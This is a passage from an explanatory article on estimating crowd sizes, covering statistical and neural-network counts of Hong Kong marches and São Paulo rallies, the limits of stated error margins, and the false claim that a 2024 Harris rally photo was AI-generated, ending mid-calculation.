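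The two counts also set limits that don't depend on the interviews. The number of people who passed at least one point must be between the larger count and the sum of the two. In 2004 Yip's team counted 125,000 people at the first point and 110,000 at the second, so at most 235,000 people passed either point. For the organisers' figure of 530,000 to be right, nearly 300,000 marchers would have had to miss both. Of more than 600 people interviewed, 77% had passed the first point, which gave a total of about 150,000. The team added 10% for people it might have missed and published 165,000, give or take 25,000.

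The standard error of the total combines three errors, where m is the number of people interviewed:

se(N) = √( se(N_A)² + (1 − q)² se(N_B)² + N_B² q(1 − q)/m ).

Suppose that each count in the worked example has a 5% standard error and that 500 people answered the interviewers. The standard error of the total then includes 2,000 from the count at A, 675 from the count at B, and about 920 from the interviews. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 2,300, or 4.3% of the total, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 49,000 to 58,000. An error at B matters less than one of the same size at A, because only 30% of the count at B is added to the total.

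### What an error of 2% leaves out

For the 2006 march, Watson and Yip report a relative standard error of 2%. *Estimating the Size of a Demonstration* (2017) repeats the calculation from the original data. Of 480 people interviewed at B, 437 had passed A, which gave an estimated total of 26,400, with a 95% interval from 25,600 to 27,200. The police said 28,000 and the organisers 58,000.

The 2% includes the sampling error of the interviews and the disagreement between people counting the same minute at the same place. It leaves out:

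- people who left before A, joined after B, or joined and left between the two
- people who took another street
- mistakes that all the counters shared
- interviewees who answered wrongly or were not typical of the marchers
- changes in the flow during the four minutes out of five when nobody counted

The last item alone could exceed 2%. The first six sampled minutes at A averaged 163, 300, 338, 246, 182 and 263 people. If the flow varied that much all afternoon, and the sampled minutes were as good as a random sample, the count at A would have a standard error of about 5%.

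A rival team's result suggests that people who avoided the counters were a larger problem. The University of Hong Kong's Public Opinion Programme (HKUPOP) counted at one point, then used telephone polls to estimate how many marchers had not passed it. HKUPOP's *Research on Mass Gatherings and Rallies* gives 33,000 to 39,000 for 2006, far outside the two-point interval. That range includes 34% added for people HKUPOP had missed, so it must have counted roughly 25,000 to 29,000, close to the two-point team's 24,000 at A. The two-point team added only 9% for the people it had missed.

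Telephone polls have their own weaknesses. The Hong Kong academics So and Chan report that in a poll after the 2003 march, 489 of 2,206 adults (22%) said they had taken part, yet the resulting estimate of the crowd was less than a tenth of the population. Either marchers were much more willing to answer the poll, or some people who said they had marched had not. Neither 9% nor 34% is therefore clearly right.

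Teams can also disagree about the people they do see. Chung's *Headcounting Experiences from July 1 Last Year and January 1 This Year* reports a 2004 count of about 149,000 at Arsenal Street, where the march entered the Admiralty district. Yip's team counted 110,000 at its station in Admiralty. A companion page of translations, also titled *The Hong Kong 7/1 March* (2005), gives a third estimate of 105,000 to 120,000, based on video frames from a footbridge there. Some marchers may have left between the stations, but the 35% gap between the first two counts is hard to reconcile with errors of a few percent.

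### The rival figures from 2003 to 2014

In 2003 people marched against a proposed national security law. Watson and Yip give estimates from 350,000, which they attribute to the police, to 700,000, which they attribute to the protesters. So and Chan, who took part in a university count that day, report that the organisers' figure was about half a million. They explain that the police used aerial photographs and a grid to estimate how many people were on the route, in Victoria Park and at the government offices at 18:00, so the police figure was not a total for the day.

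So and Chan's team estimated that 264,000 people passed under its camera. In the telephone poll, 57.1% of those who said they marched had passed that point, and 264,000 divided by 0.571 is 462,000. The published range, 429,000 to 502,000, includes only the poll's sampling error. The team also adjusted the police figure. It added 13,000 people for a parallel road that its cameras had missed, then divided by the 75.4% of polled marchers who said they were there at 18:00, which gave 481,000. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on the same poll.

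By 2011 the estimates were much further apart in relative terms, ranging from 60,000 to 220,000. HKUPOP's estimate of 59,000 to 67,000 supports the lower figure. For 2014, Ng and Ng of the *South China Morning Post* report a police figure of 98,600 for the peak and an organisers' figure of 510,000 for the total. Someone online claimed 1.3 million.

| 1 July march | Lower public figure | Higher public figure | Midpoint | HKUPOP estimate |
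|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 525,000 | 429,000–502,000 |
| 2004 | 200,000 | 530,000 | 365,000 | 180,000–207,000 |
| 2006 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 43,000 | 33,000–39,000 |
| 2011 | 60,000 | 220,000 | 140,000 | 59,000–67,000 |
| 2014 | 98,600 | 510,000 | 304,000 | 150,000–166,000 |

The midpoint of the public figures is above HKUPOP's range every year, and about twice as high in 2004, 2011 and 2014. No fixed correction to the organisers' numbers would work either, because their ratio to HKUPOP's estimates varies from about 1.5 to 3.5.

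### A physical check on the 2011 vigil

Readers can sometimes test a disputed total without trusting either side. On 4 June 2011 people held a candlelight vigil in Victoria Park on the anniversary of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing. The police said 77,000 people attended, and the organisers said 150,000. Watson and Yip report that major news agencies used only the higher figure. They put the area at 42,000 square metres.

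Over that area, the police figure implies a density of 1.8 people per square metre and the organisers' figure 3.6. Watson and Yip estimated the actual density at slightly under 2, the level Jacobs associated with a solid crowd. People can stand at 3.6 per square metre, so the organisers' figure was not physically impossible. But the whole area would have had to be packed almost as tightly as the front of a rock concert, and the crowd was much looser than that.

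The check gives stronger grounds for rejecting 150,000 than for confirming 77,000. At the 2004 vigil, Chung's team laid out three-metre squares of rope on the park's football pitches and found an average of 25.3 people in each, or 2.8 per square metre, well above Watson and Yip's estimate for 2011. At that density 42,000 square metres would hold 118,000 people, though the pitches were probably fuller than the paths around them. For the 2009 vigil, HKUPOP estimated 108,000 to 132,000 people. A cautious reader in 2011 could have rejected the organisers' figure and still allowed for a crowd well above the police figure.

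### A ceiling for a march

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how many people can be on a route at once. After the "Unite the Kingdom" march in London in September 2025, its organiser repeatedly claimed that three million people had attended. Full Fact asked Milad Haghani to check. He assumed a road 20 metres wide and 700 metres long, then doubled the area to be generous, which gave 28,000 square metres. Fitting three million people into that space would mean more than 100 per square metre. When Haghani once packed volunteers together as tightly as he could, he briefly reached nine per square metre.

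People may come and go, however, so the ceiling for a whole march also needs a duration. The number passing a point is

route width × walking speed × density × duration.

People slow down as they get closer together, so an analyst can't combine the highest speed with the highest density. At 1.3 metres per second and four people per square metre, the formula would give 5.2 people per second for every metre of width, about three times what crowds achieve. *Enhanced empirical data for the fundamental diagram and the flow through bottlenecks* (Seyfried, Boltes and colleagues, 2008) compares planning guides and measurements, and finds maximum flows between 1.2 and 1.8 people per metre per second. Some laboratory crowds exceeded this range at narrow openings, so a total slightly above the ceiling this range implies is not necessarily false.

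In June 2019 Hong Kong's organisers claimed that two million people had marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The route included Hennessy Road, which Steve Doig measured for CJR as about 25 metres wide. At 1.8 people per metre of width per second, 45 people could pass each second, so two million would take more than 12 hours. At 1.2, they would take more than 18. The claim could therefore be true only if the march was extremely long or filled several parallel streets, and a fact-checker can look for evidence of either. Yip told Reuters (*In Hong Kong, science of crowd counting comes into focus*) that 500,000 to 800,000 people appeared to have taken part, but he had no team there.

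An AI system can do this calculation with a map and the march's start and end times. The calculation doesn't use a photograph, so the ceiling still holds if the user's picture turns out to be fake.

### The AI-assisted count of 1 July 2019

Two weeks later, Yip's group and a computer-vision company counted the annual march using both people and AI. *An integrated framework of mobile crowd estimation* (Chow, Yip and Wong, 2023) describes the result as the first automatic count of a march with hundreds of thousands of people. At each of two footbridges over Hennessy Road, six or seven volunteers counted for one minute in every five. Three iPads at point A and four at point B filmed the marchers from behind to protect their privacy. Software detected each person, tracked them from frame to frame, and counted them when they crossed a virtual line.

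The software had seven settings. Every half hour, analysts counted the people in a one-minute clip by hand and kept the setting whose count came closest to theirs. The AI count therefore depended partly on human counting, so some agreement between the two was built in.

At A the methods agreed well, with 202,825 by hand and 198,698 by AI. At B they did not. The volunteers stopped early because of a misunderstanding, at around 19:30, and had counted 135,525 people. The software became unreliable after dark, and by 19:19 it had counted 223,395, or 65% more over nearly the same period. The researchers fitted curves to both series to fill in the rest of the evening, which raised the totals at B to 190,387 and 288,909. They then averaged the two methods at each point, giving 200,762 at A and 239,648 at B. Of 500 people interviewed at B, 68.2% had passed A. The final estimate was

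200,762 + 239,648 × 0.318 = 276,970,

with a 95% interval from 263,663 to 290,276. The police had said 190,000, which was a figure for the peak, and the organisers 550,000.

The interval is too narrow because it treats each head count as a Poisson variable, whose standard error is the square root of the count. For 200,762 people that is about 450, or 0.2%, while the two methods differed by almost 100,000 at B. The volunteers' counts alone would have given a total of 263,368 and the AI's alone 290,571, both just outside the interval. These totals differ by only about 27,000 because, as in the worked example, less than a third of the count at B counts toward the total. Deng, in *Hong Kong start-up behind protest crowd-counting using AI*, gave the project's original result as 265,000, so the later revision changed the result by most of the stated margin.

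Even with better software, the design would have missed people who left before A, joined after B, or marched only between them. Some protesters also broke through a police barricade and took a parallel road around A. The team had expected a detour and counted 22,772 people there, but did not add them to the total because observers saw most rejoin the main route and pass B. HKPORI (2019), the successor to HKUPOP, warned that the true number of marchers was usually 1.3 to 1.6 times the count at a station. Multiplying the averaged counts at A and B by those factors gives totals from 261,000 to 383,000, a more believable range than the published one.

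The organisers' figure of 550,000 still looks too high. The physical ceiling does not rule it out, because at 45 people per second about 600,000 could have passed A in the 225 minutes the march took to go by. But even if nobody passed both points, the averaged head counts would put only 440,000 people past one or the other, and the AI's higher figures would put 488,000. For 550,000 to be right, at least 60,000 more people would have had to miss both points.

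Researchers have since worked on counting from a drone that flies along the route. The software has to recognise the same person in successive frames so that it adds only new arrivals. In *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones*, Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods performed poorly on dense crowds. Their own method reduced the counting error by 47.4%. Their videos contain 27,866 tracked pedestrians in all, about a tenth of the estimated 2019 march. Even a perfect count from one flight would miss marchers who had already left or had not yet arrived.

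## Counting heads with a neural network (São Paulo, 2022 to 2026)

Since 2022, the Monitor do Debate Político no Meio Digital, a University of São Paulo group that studies political debate in digital media, has used a neural network to count crowds from drone photographs. It counts people standing in place, whereas the software in Hong Kong counted marchers as they walked past a camera. The group often publishes its count on the day of the event, usually with a margin of 12% either way.

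The monitor's most disputed figure is for a rally on 25 February 2024. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president, called his supporters to Avenida Paulista, São Paulo's main avenue, while federal police were investigating him over an alleged coup plot. The Irish Times' *Bolsonaro rally exposes a weakened political leader* (2024) reported that he had described a photograph of the event as its most important part. The monitor estimated that the crowd peaked at 185,000, while the state government estimated 600,000, or 750,000 with the side streets.

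### From drone photographs to points

*Estimativa de Público* (Ortellado, Moretto and Siqueira, 2024) describes how the monitor counted the rally. The team took 43 photographs between 15:00 and 17:00 and chose eleven that covered its length without overlapping, so that nobody appeared twice. They cut each photograph into eight pieces and ran a network called P2PNet on all 88. The total for 17:00 was 45,030 people, plus or minus 5,400.

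P2PNet (Point to Point Network) marks each head it finds with a point. *Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. The network divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and places four candidate points in each. For every candidate, it calculates a small shift in position and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the point is a head. A square of 128 by 128 pixels has 256 cells and therefore 1,024 candidates, far more than the number of people the square could show.

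The second stage happens only in training, on photographs in which people have already marked every head. The training program has to decide which candidate should represent which head. If it simply gave each head its nearest candidate, two heads close together could share one, and the network would learn to undercount. If it gave each candidate its nearest head, several candidates could claim the same person, and the network would learn to overcount. Song and colleagues instead match them one to one, using an algorithm that finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is

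0.05 × distance in pixels − confidence.

Suppose two candidates lie near the same head. One is 4 pixels away with a confidence of 0.60, so its cost is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. The other is 10 pixels away with a confidence of 0.95, so its cost is 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45. The second gets the match because its cost is lower, even though it is further away. Training then moves the second candidate towards the head and raises its confidence, and lowers the confidence of every unmatched candidate, including the first.

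The third stage is the count. A new photograph has no marked heads to match the candidates to, so the program counts the candidates with a confidence above 0.5.

Most earlier counting networks produced a density map instead. In their training data, each marked head becomes a small blur whose values add up to one. Such a network learns to assign a fraction of a person to every pixel, and the count is the sum of those fractions. For example, 200 pixels with a value of 0.02 each add four people to the total, even if no single pixel looks much like a head.

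The two designs therefore tend to fail differently. In a blurred corner where 100 heads each get a confidence of 0.45, P2PNet counts nobody, while a density map might still add up to something near 100. But small density values over trees or paving can also add people who do not exist, and an analyst cannot point to them individually. With P2PNet, an analyst can see in the marked photograph which heads the network missed and which flags or balloons it counted.

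Neither design was clearly more accurate in 2021. P2PNet had the lowest average error on several standard sets of test photographs. On one large set, however, its average error was 85 people per image, compared with 71 for a rival that did not locate individuals. *FGENet* (2024) calls P2PNet the first crowd counter based on points, but criticises such methods for neglecting noise in the data.

Ortellado and colleagues give two accuracy figures for individual heads, 72.9% and 69.5%. They are identical to the precision and recall that Song and colleagues obtained on a public benchmark, so they almost certainly do not come from photographs of the rally. Precision is the share of the network's points that match a real head, and recall is the share of real heads that get a point. In a crowd of 1,000, the network would find 695 people, miss 305, and mark about 258 points that match nobody. Its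 count would be 953, only 5% too low, because the false points make up for most of the missed people. A count can therefore be fairly accurate even when the network is often wrong about individuals, but only while the two kinds of error stay in balance.

### What a margin of 12% covers

Ortellado and colleagues explain that the 12% is the software's mean absolute percentage error on aerial images with more than 500 people, which is the average size of its errors as a percentage of the true count. Newspapers usually call it a margin of error, as Congresso em Foco's *Ato bolsonarista no Rio juntou 18,3 mil pessoas, segundo pesquisa* did for a rally in Rio de Janeiro. Readers know that phrase from opinion polls, where it normally refers to a 95% interval. An average error of 12% doesn't show what share of estimates fall within 12% of the true count, because that share can be almost anything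 for the same average.

If the software is off by 2% on nine of ten test images and by 102% on the tenth, the average error is 12%, and a margin of 12% contains the true count nine times out of ten. If it is off by 13% on nine and by 3% on the tenth, the average is again 12%, but the margin contains the true count only once.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 12% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15%. A margin of 12% would then contain the true count only about 57% of the time. A 90% interval would need a margin of about 25%, which for the 17:00 count means a range of 34,000 to 56,000 instead of the published 39,600 to 50,400.

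Very large errors are probably more common in practice than a bell curve would predict. On the benchmark with the 72.9% precision, P2PNet's average error was 77 people per image, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 362. If the errors followed a bell curve, the second figure would be only about 1.25 times the first. The gap is partly due to the benchmark's mix of small and enormous crowds, but it also shows that a few images produced very large errors.

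The monitor's total adds the counts from eleven photographs, so it could be more accurate than the count from any one of them. If the photographs held equal numbers of people and their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 15% to about 4.5%, and the 12% margin would contain the true number about 99% of the time. But the same software processed all eleven, so they may share an error, as the zones of El-Baz's grid did. If flags and trees made the software miss 15% of the people in every photograph, and the random error was still 4.5%, the margin would contain the true number only about a quarter of the time.

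So the test error alone isn't enough to work out how often the published margin would contain the true count, which could be anywhere from very rarely to nearly always. That also depends on how similar the test images were to those of the rally. The 17:00 count averages 512 people per piece, barely above the 500 for which the 12% applies, so many of the less crowded pieces must have held fewer than 500. Ortellado and colleagues don't say whether the test images were whole photographs or pieces, or how many there were.

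The team could measure the error on its own photographs by having volunteers count the heads in 20 or 30 of the 88 pieces, chosen at random, and comparing their totals with the software's. This would give an error estimate for this crowd instead of an average from other scenes, but neither count would include people the drone could not see.

### Where 185,000 came from

Most newspapers quoted the figure of 185,000, which had no margin of error. Ortellado and colleagues called it their "estimate" for the peak at 15:00, but their method section doesn't explain how they reached it. They did give a margin for their "count" of 45,030 people at 17:00. Jornal da Chapada's *Imagens aéreas mostram bolsonaristas reunidos em protesto em apoio ao ex-presidente* (2024), a reprint of a CNN Brasil article, described the monitor's work as a projection from aerial images. Ortellado told CNN Brasil that the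 final number referred to the moment of greatest concentration.

This wording suggests that 185,000 was an extrapolation and not a sum of points, but the report is too brief to confirm it. The team had photographs from 15:00, so it may have run the software on some of them and scaled up, or judged the density by eye and multiplied by the area. These methods would have different errors, and the 12% for a complete count would not automatically apply to either. If the team used the software on the same framing, each piece would have held about 2,100 people on average, four times as many as at 17:00, with smaller gaps between heads.

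The 15:00 figure is 4.1 times the 17:00 figure, so three-quarters of the crowd would have had to leave within two hours. That is possible, since Bolsonaro began his speech shortly after 16:00 and people often go home after the main speaker. The peak came an hour before he spoke, which is a little surprising. If the team photographed the whole avenue only at 15:00 and 17:00, it could have missed a larger crowd in between, much as the helicopter crew in Washington in 1995 had no pictures from the middle of the day.

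The distinction disappeared as the figure spread. The Brazilian Report, an English-language news site, gave 185,000 as a maximum with a 12% margin of error, which would mean 163,000 to 207,000. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that 185,000 people had "joined" the rally, which makes a count at one moment sound like total attendance. An AI system that searches the web for this rally will find many articles with the same number, but they all repeat one estimate, so their agreement isn't additional evidence for it.

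The monitor's own comparison with earlier events also depends on the 185,000 figure. In Jornal do Campus (2024), the university's student newspaper, Ortellado called the rally the largest demonstration the group had recorded in two years. That is true by a wide margin if the crowd was 185,000, but the documented count of 45,030 is smaller than the monitor's figures for President Lula's victory party in October 2022 (58,200) and for a Bolsonaro rally on Copacabana beach that September (64,600). Photographs of the packed avenue make it very likely that the crowd was much larger at 15:00 than at 17:00, but a reader can't check how much larger.

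### The state government's figures

São Paulo's public security department announced a crowd of 600,000 on the avenue, or 750,000 including the nearby streets. The Brazilian Report noted that people disputed these figures because the state published so little about them and because the governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, was one of the rally's main speakers.

It is unclear who made the 750,000 estimate. According to The Irish Times, the state's security secretary attributed it to the military police, who denied any part in it. But the police spokesman, Emerson Massera, later described the calculation to Jornal do Campus as the force's own. Officers multiplied area by density, using aerial images and observers on the ground to estimate the density of each zone. The published account does not give the areas or the densities.

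The size of the avenue allows a rough check. Jornal do Campus cites a measurement of 136,000 square metres by the polling institute Datafolha, which includes pavements, bus stops, flower beds and cycle lanes. The paper allows four people per square metre and prints a maximum of 528,000, though multiplying its own figures gives 544,000. A crowd of 600,000 would need an average of 4.4 people per square metre over the entire avenue. Jacobs considered four per square metre a very dense crowd. If people filled only half the avenue, the density would be 8.8, close to the nine that Haghani's volunteers briefly reached.

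This is strong evidence against 600,000, but weaker evidence for 185,000. A crowd of 185,000 would stand at 1.4 people per square metre if it filled the whole avenue, and at 2.7 if it filled half. Both densities are ordinary for a rally, but so are those for 120,000 or 250,000 people. The government's other figure, 750,000, includes 150,000 people in side streets that the monitor's photographs did not cover, so the fair comparison is between 185,000 and 600,000.

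The police had also estimated a crowd of 125,000 at a Bolsonaro rally on the same avenue on 7 September 2021, when João Doria, of a different party, governed the state. The monitor did not count crowds in 2021, so the two methods cannot be compared on that rally.

### Later counts and the charge of bias

Bolsonaro's supporters attacked the monitor on social media after the 2024 rally and accused its researchers of being partisan. Some shared a video comparing the rally with the city's 2023 LGBT parade to argue that the estimate must be wrong. CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, records that the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos rated this claim "not verifiable". Such a comparison needs pictures of the same area at comparable moments, as with the Washington photographs of 2017.

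Ortellado replied in Jornal do Campus that people were used to inflated figures for public events, often guesses, so a realistic number looked small. He conceded that the software could miss people or mistake objects for heads, but argued that these errors could not explain a gap between 180,000 and 750,000. He is right about the size of the gap, but his answer does not fully apply to the figure he was defending, because the report describes the software's error only for the 17:00 count.

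Comparing the monitor's counts with rival figures at other rallies, including those of the left, better answers the charge of bias. Congresso em Foco's *Grupo da USP aponta 6,6 mil em ato por prisão de Bolsonaro* reports that the monitor counted 6,600 people at a protest calling for Bolsonaro's imprisonment, while the organiser Guilherme Boulos insisted there were at least 25,000. Congresso em Foco's *Ato pela anistia reuniu 4 mil pessoas, segundo USP* (2025) describes a similar gap at a rally for an amnesty in Brasília, where the monitor counted 4,000 and the president of Bolsonaro's party announced 10,000 from the stage. *Ato pró-Bolsonaro reúne 37,6 mil apoiadores na Paulista*, a list of press headlines, includes a count by the news site Poder360 for a Bolsonaro rally in June 2025.

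| Event | Monitor's figure | Rival figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro rally, São Paulo, February 2024 | 185,000 | 600,000 (state government) | 3.2 |
| Protest for Bolsonaro's imprisonment, São Paulo | 6,600 | 25,000 or more (organiser) | 3.8 or more |
| Amnesty rally, Brasília, May 2025 | 4,000 | 10,000 (party president) | 2.5 |
| Bolsonaro rally, São Paulo, June 2025 | 12,400 | 16,400 (Poder360) | 1.3 |

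The monitor's figures were far below those of politicians on both sides, which hostility to one side would not easily explain. The counts could still be wrong, because software that missed half of every crowd would produce the same pattern. The gap was largest in Rio de Janeiro. *Parada LGBTQIA+*, another list of headlines, reports that the state's police put one Bolsonaro rally at almost 22 times the monitor's figure, and that a legislator took the matter to prosecutors.

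The comparison with Poder360 is the most informative because the site was not promoting the rally. Correio Braziliense's *O menor ato de Bolsonaro em SP* (2025) reports that the monitor took 34 aerial images that day, selected five, and counted 12,400 people at the 15:40 peak, plus or minus 1,500. Poder360's count of 16,400 is well above that range. If each count instead had a standard error of 15%, as the bell-curve calculation suggests, a difference of 4,000 would be unremarkable, at about 1.3 standard errors. The two may also have counted at different times. Either way, a range of 10,900 to 13,900 was too narrow to cover the counts that careful people could reach.

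The monitor's figures for Avenida Paulista have since gone up and down. Congresso em Foco's *Ato de Bolsonaro na Paulista reúne 44,9 mil pessoas, diz USP* (2025) gives a count of 44,900 for April 2025, before the 12,400 in June. On 7 September 2026, Brazil's independence day, Bolsonaro's son Flávio held a rally there. Jornal de Brasília's *Monitor da USP estima 28,5 mil pessoas em ato de Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) gives a count of 28,500 at 16:32, with a range of 25,100 to 32,000. These reports improve on the 2024 report by giving the exact minute of the peak.

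InfoMoney's *Monitor da USP estima 28,5 mil pessoas em ato de Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) adds that the crowd was 32.5% smaller than the 42,200 of a year earlier. The more error the two counts share, the stronger the evidence that the crowd shrank. If each count had an independent standard error of 15%, the fall of 13,700 would be 1.8 standard errors, slightly too small to pass the usual 95% test. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the fall would be about 3.5 standard errors and very unlikely to arise by chance. The same group used the same kind of software on the same avenue, so a substantial correlation is plausible and the fall is probably real.

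### Giving a counting network a real interval

Researchers have several ways to replace an average test error with an interval for the photograph at hand. One is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that each learn from a different random selection of the training photographs. Where the training data were plentiful, the networks should give similar counts, and where they were thin the counts should spread out. *Crowd Counting with Decomposed Uncertainty*, the 2019 paper that counted the inauguration images, combines this spread with each network's own estimate of the noise in the picture. The two parts add up as variances:

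total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance between their counts.

Suppose five networks count 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 people, and each estimates its own standard error at 100. The average of their variances is 10,000, and the variance between the counts is 5,000. The total is 15,000, so the standard error is about 122, and the 90% interval runs from about 800 to 1,200.

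Such an interval is still only the networks' estimate of their own error, and it is often too narrow. In *As easy as 1, 2... 4?* (2019), Eaton-Rosen and colleagues tested counting methods on medical images and found that, before calibration, the intervals contained only 9% to 61% of the true counts. Those networks are old and the images are of a different kind, but the result shows how wrong an interval can be when nobody has checked it against known counts.

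To recalibrate the intervals, an analyst makes that comparison and then corrects their width. She takes, say, 200 photographs with known counts that were not used in training. For each, she divides the size of the counting error by the standard error the networks estimated, and sorts the 200 results. For a 90% interval, she takes the 181st smallest. If it is 2.8, future intervals should extend 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.645. In the example above, the range widens from 800–1,200 to about 660–1,340.

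If the new photograph is effectively a random draw from the same source as the 200, the interval is mathematically guaranteed to contain its true count at least 90% of the time, however the errors are distributed. That rate is an average over many photographs, so it may be lower for dense crowds. The guarantee also fails if the source changes, for example from sunny daytime drone photographs to a phone picture taken at night. Existing methods performed poorly on Fan and colleagues' drone videos, a recent example of the risk in moving software to new conditions.

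Another approach gives each part of the image a lower and an upper density instead of a single value. *Evaluating Crowd Density Estimators via Their Uncertainty Bounds* (2019) tests bounds of this kind. The sums of the lower and upper values give a minimum and a maximum for the crowd. This range is easy to explain to readers, but its width depends heavily on how the errors in the parts combine. If there are 88 parts with 500 people each, give or take 100, adding the bounds gives 44,000 plus or minus 8,800, or 20%, which allows for every part being wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would combine to only about 940, or 2%. The right margin for a real rally lies somewhere between, and hand counts of several parts would help to find it.

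Testing any of these methods means measuring coverage, or how often its intervals contain the true number. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) does this for a related problem, predicting how many pedestrians will be at an event over the next 40 time steps. It measures how often the interval for the next step contains the true count, and how often all 40 intervals in a forecast do. The second standard is much harder to meet. If each interval had 90% coverage and the errors were independent, all 40 would be right in only 1.5% of forecasts. Nobody can measure coverage for the São Paulo margins, because the true sizes of the rallies are unknown.

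### A generated head counts as a head

All these intervals describe how well the software counts the heads in a picture, not whether the people existed. P2PNet is trained on photographs marked with the positions of heads, with no label for whether a picture is genuine, recent or from the place in its caption. Its confidence score therefore measures only how much a spot looks like a head. If an image generator draws a convincing head, nothing in this training would lead the network to score it below a real one.

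Suppose someone takes a genuine photograph of 2,000 people and uses AI to add another 5,000. A good counter will return about 7,000, and the monitor's margin will give a range of 6,200 to 7,800. That count may be accurate for the image, but it is 3.5 times the size of the real crowd.

An ensemble does not solve the problem, because its members have all learned what heads look like from similar photographs and will tend to agree about well-drawn generated heads as they do about real ones. A clean synthetic picture, evenly lit and with nobody half hidden behind a flag, might even produce a narrower interval than a genuine one. Badly drawn faces could make the networks disagree, but so could rain, darkness or a dirty lens, so a wide interval isn't a sign of forgery. Recalibration cannot help unless the calibration photographs include fakes in about the same proportion as the pictures users send,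 and nobody knows that proportion.

A counting network such as P2PNet also cannot detect that a picture is old or miscaptioned, and would count the people in it as usual. People shared one photograph as proof that two million attended the February rally, which Aos Fatos rated not credible (CIMPLE Explorer, 2024). CIMPLE Explorer (2026) lists almost the same claim about Avenida Paulista on 1 March 2026, in a fact-check of posts that used old videos to inflate attendance. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, found genuine footage of the 2024 rally falsely described as a pro-Israel protest of "over a million".

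The São Paulo counts do not have this weakness, because the researchers flew the drone themselves. They know when and where they took each picture and can show that the eleven photographs do not overlap. This knowledge comes from their fieldwork, not the network, and a chatbot user who uploads a photograph from social media does not provide it. Even if the software's 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated for genuine pictures, and there is a 70% chance that this one is genuine, the probability that the interval contains the true number in the crowd is only 63%, plus the small chance that a false picture gives a correct interval by accident.

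## A real crowd dismissed as AI-generated (Detroit, 2024)

People can also wrongly reject a genuine photograph. On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, then the US vice president and Democratic presidential candidate, held a rally at a hangar at Detroit's main airport. One of her campaign staff photographed a large crowd in front of her plane. Four days later her opponent, Donald Trump, told his followers that the people in the picture did not exist.

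### How the claim spread

*Crowd Photos at a Harris-Walz Rally Were Not Generated by AI* (Gattuso, 2024) traced the picture to Ben Sarle, a campaign official whose colleague Bhavik Lathia posted it on X. According to PolitiFact (2024), blogs linked to Italy and India questioned the rally photographs on 8 and 9 August. By 12:46 on 10 August, paying users of X were sharing close-ups of the plane and arguing that its shiny surface should have reflected the crowd. Two hours later the conservative commentator Chuck Callesto called the picture a "FAKE crowd photo" in a post that had 14.4 million views by the evening of 12 August. The fighter Jake Shields and the commentator Dinesh D'Souza repeated the accusation that afternoon and evening.

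Trump shared a screenshot of Callesto's post on 11 August. The Daily Beast's *Trump Rolls Out Bonkers Harris Plane Conspiracy* quotes his message, which said that an airport maintenance worker had noticed the fakery and that the reflection confirmed it. A minute later he posted a second picture of the crowd and called that fake too. When a reporter challenged him on 14 August, he replied, "Well I can't say what was there, who was there" (Joffe-Block, 2024, *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated...*).

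### The supposed signs of fakery

The accusers pointed to three details, each of which has an ordinary explanation:

- The plane reflected no crowd. Light leaves a mirror at the same angle at which it arrives, and the plane stood at an angle to the crowd, so its engine reflected another part of the airport, as Payne (2024), in *Kamala Harris' August 8, 2024, Detroit Rally Photo Is NOT AI-Generated*, explained.
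- Many heads and bodies had pale halos. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, attributed these to the unusual lighting in the hangar.
- Some hands looked distorted. People were looking at a low-resolution copy.

Farid also built a 3D model of the plane, the crowd and the camera. FactCheck.org's *Harris Drew a Crowd in Detroit* (2024) quotes his finding that even a large crowd reflected in the plane as "only a tiny sliver". The Getty photographer Andrew Harnik told The Daily Beast that the plane was quite far from the crowd, and that a zoom lens can make the two look much closer together. So viewers had reason to expect a larger reflection than the real scene could produce.

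If Farid's model is right, a viewer would be very likely to see no crowd reflected in the plane whether the crowd was real or fake. The missing reflection therefore barely favours either hypothesis. Its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is, is close to 1. FactCheck.org found that some photographs of Trump's rallies at similar venues also show no crowd reflected in the plane.

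Checking for distorted hands was more reasonable, because image generators often drew hands badly in 2024. But saving a photograph at low quality can also make hands look distorted, so the accusers should have looked for a sharper copy first.

Farid ran the picture through two detection models and found no sign of AI. He also compared several versions of it and found only changes to brightness or contrast, and perhaps some sharpening. Payne got the same result from two online detectors, though detectors make mistakes, so their results alone would not have settled the matter.

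### Independent views and copies

The strongest evidence came from other cameras. C-SPAN, the Detroit Free Press and Fox Business, whose owner also runs the conservative channel Fox News, showed the crowd live. Photographers from the Associated Press, Getty, Reuters and the Turkish agency Anadolu took their own pictures. The Detroit News filmed inside and outside the hangar before, during and after the rally. ABC News' *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally...* reports that Associated Press journalists saw the crowd, and NPR's Tamara Keith was there too. The live footage was especially hard to dismiss because it aired three days before the accusation became popular.

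Independent views of a scene are strong evidence because the probabilities of a false match multiply. Suppose the scene were fabricated, and each of three sources had a one-in-ten chance of matching it anyway. If the sources are independent, the probability that all three match is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the second and third copy the first, they match whenever it does, so the probability stays at one in ten.

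If a real crowd would certainly make all three match, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 for independent sources and 10 for copies. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the crowd was real should end up 99.9% confident in the first case and about 91% confident in the second.

A small doubt about independence removes much of this advantage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the three sources secretly share one origin. The probability of a false match becomes

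0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595,

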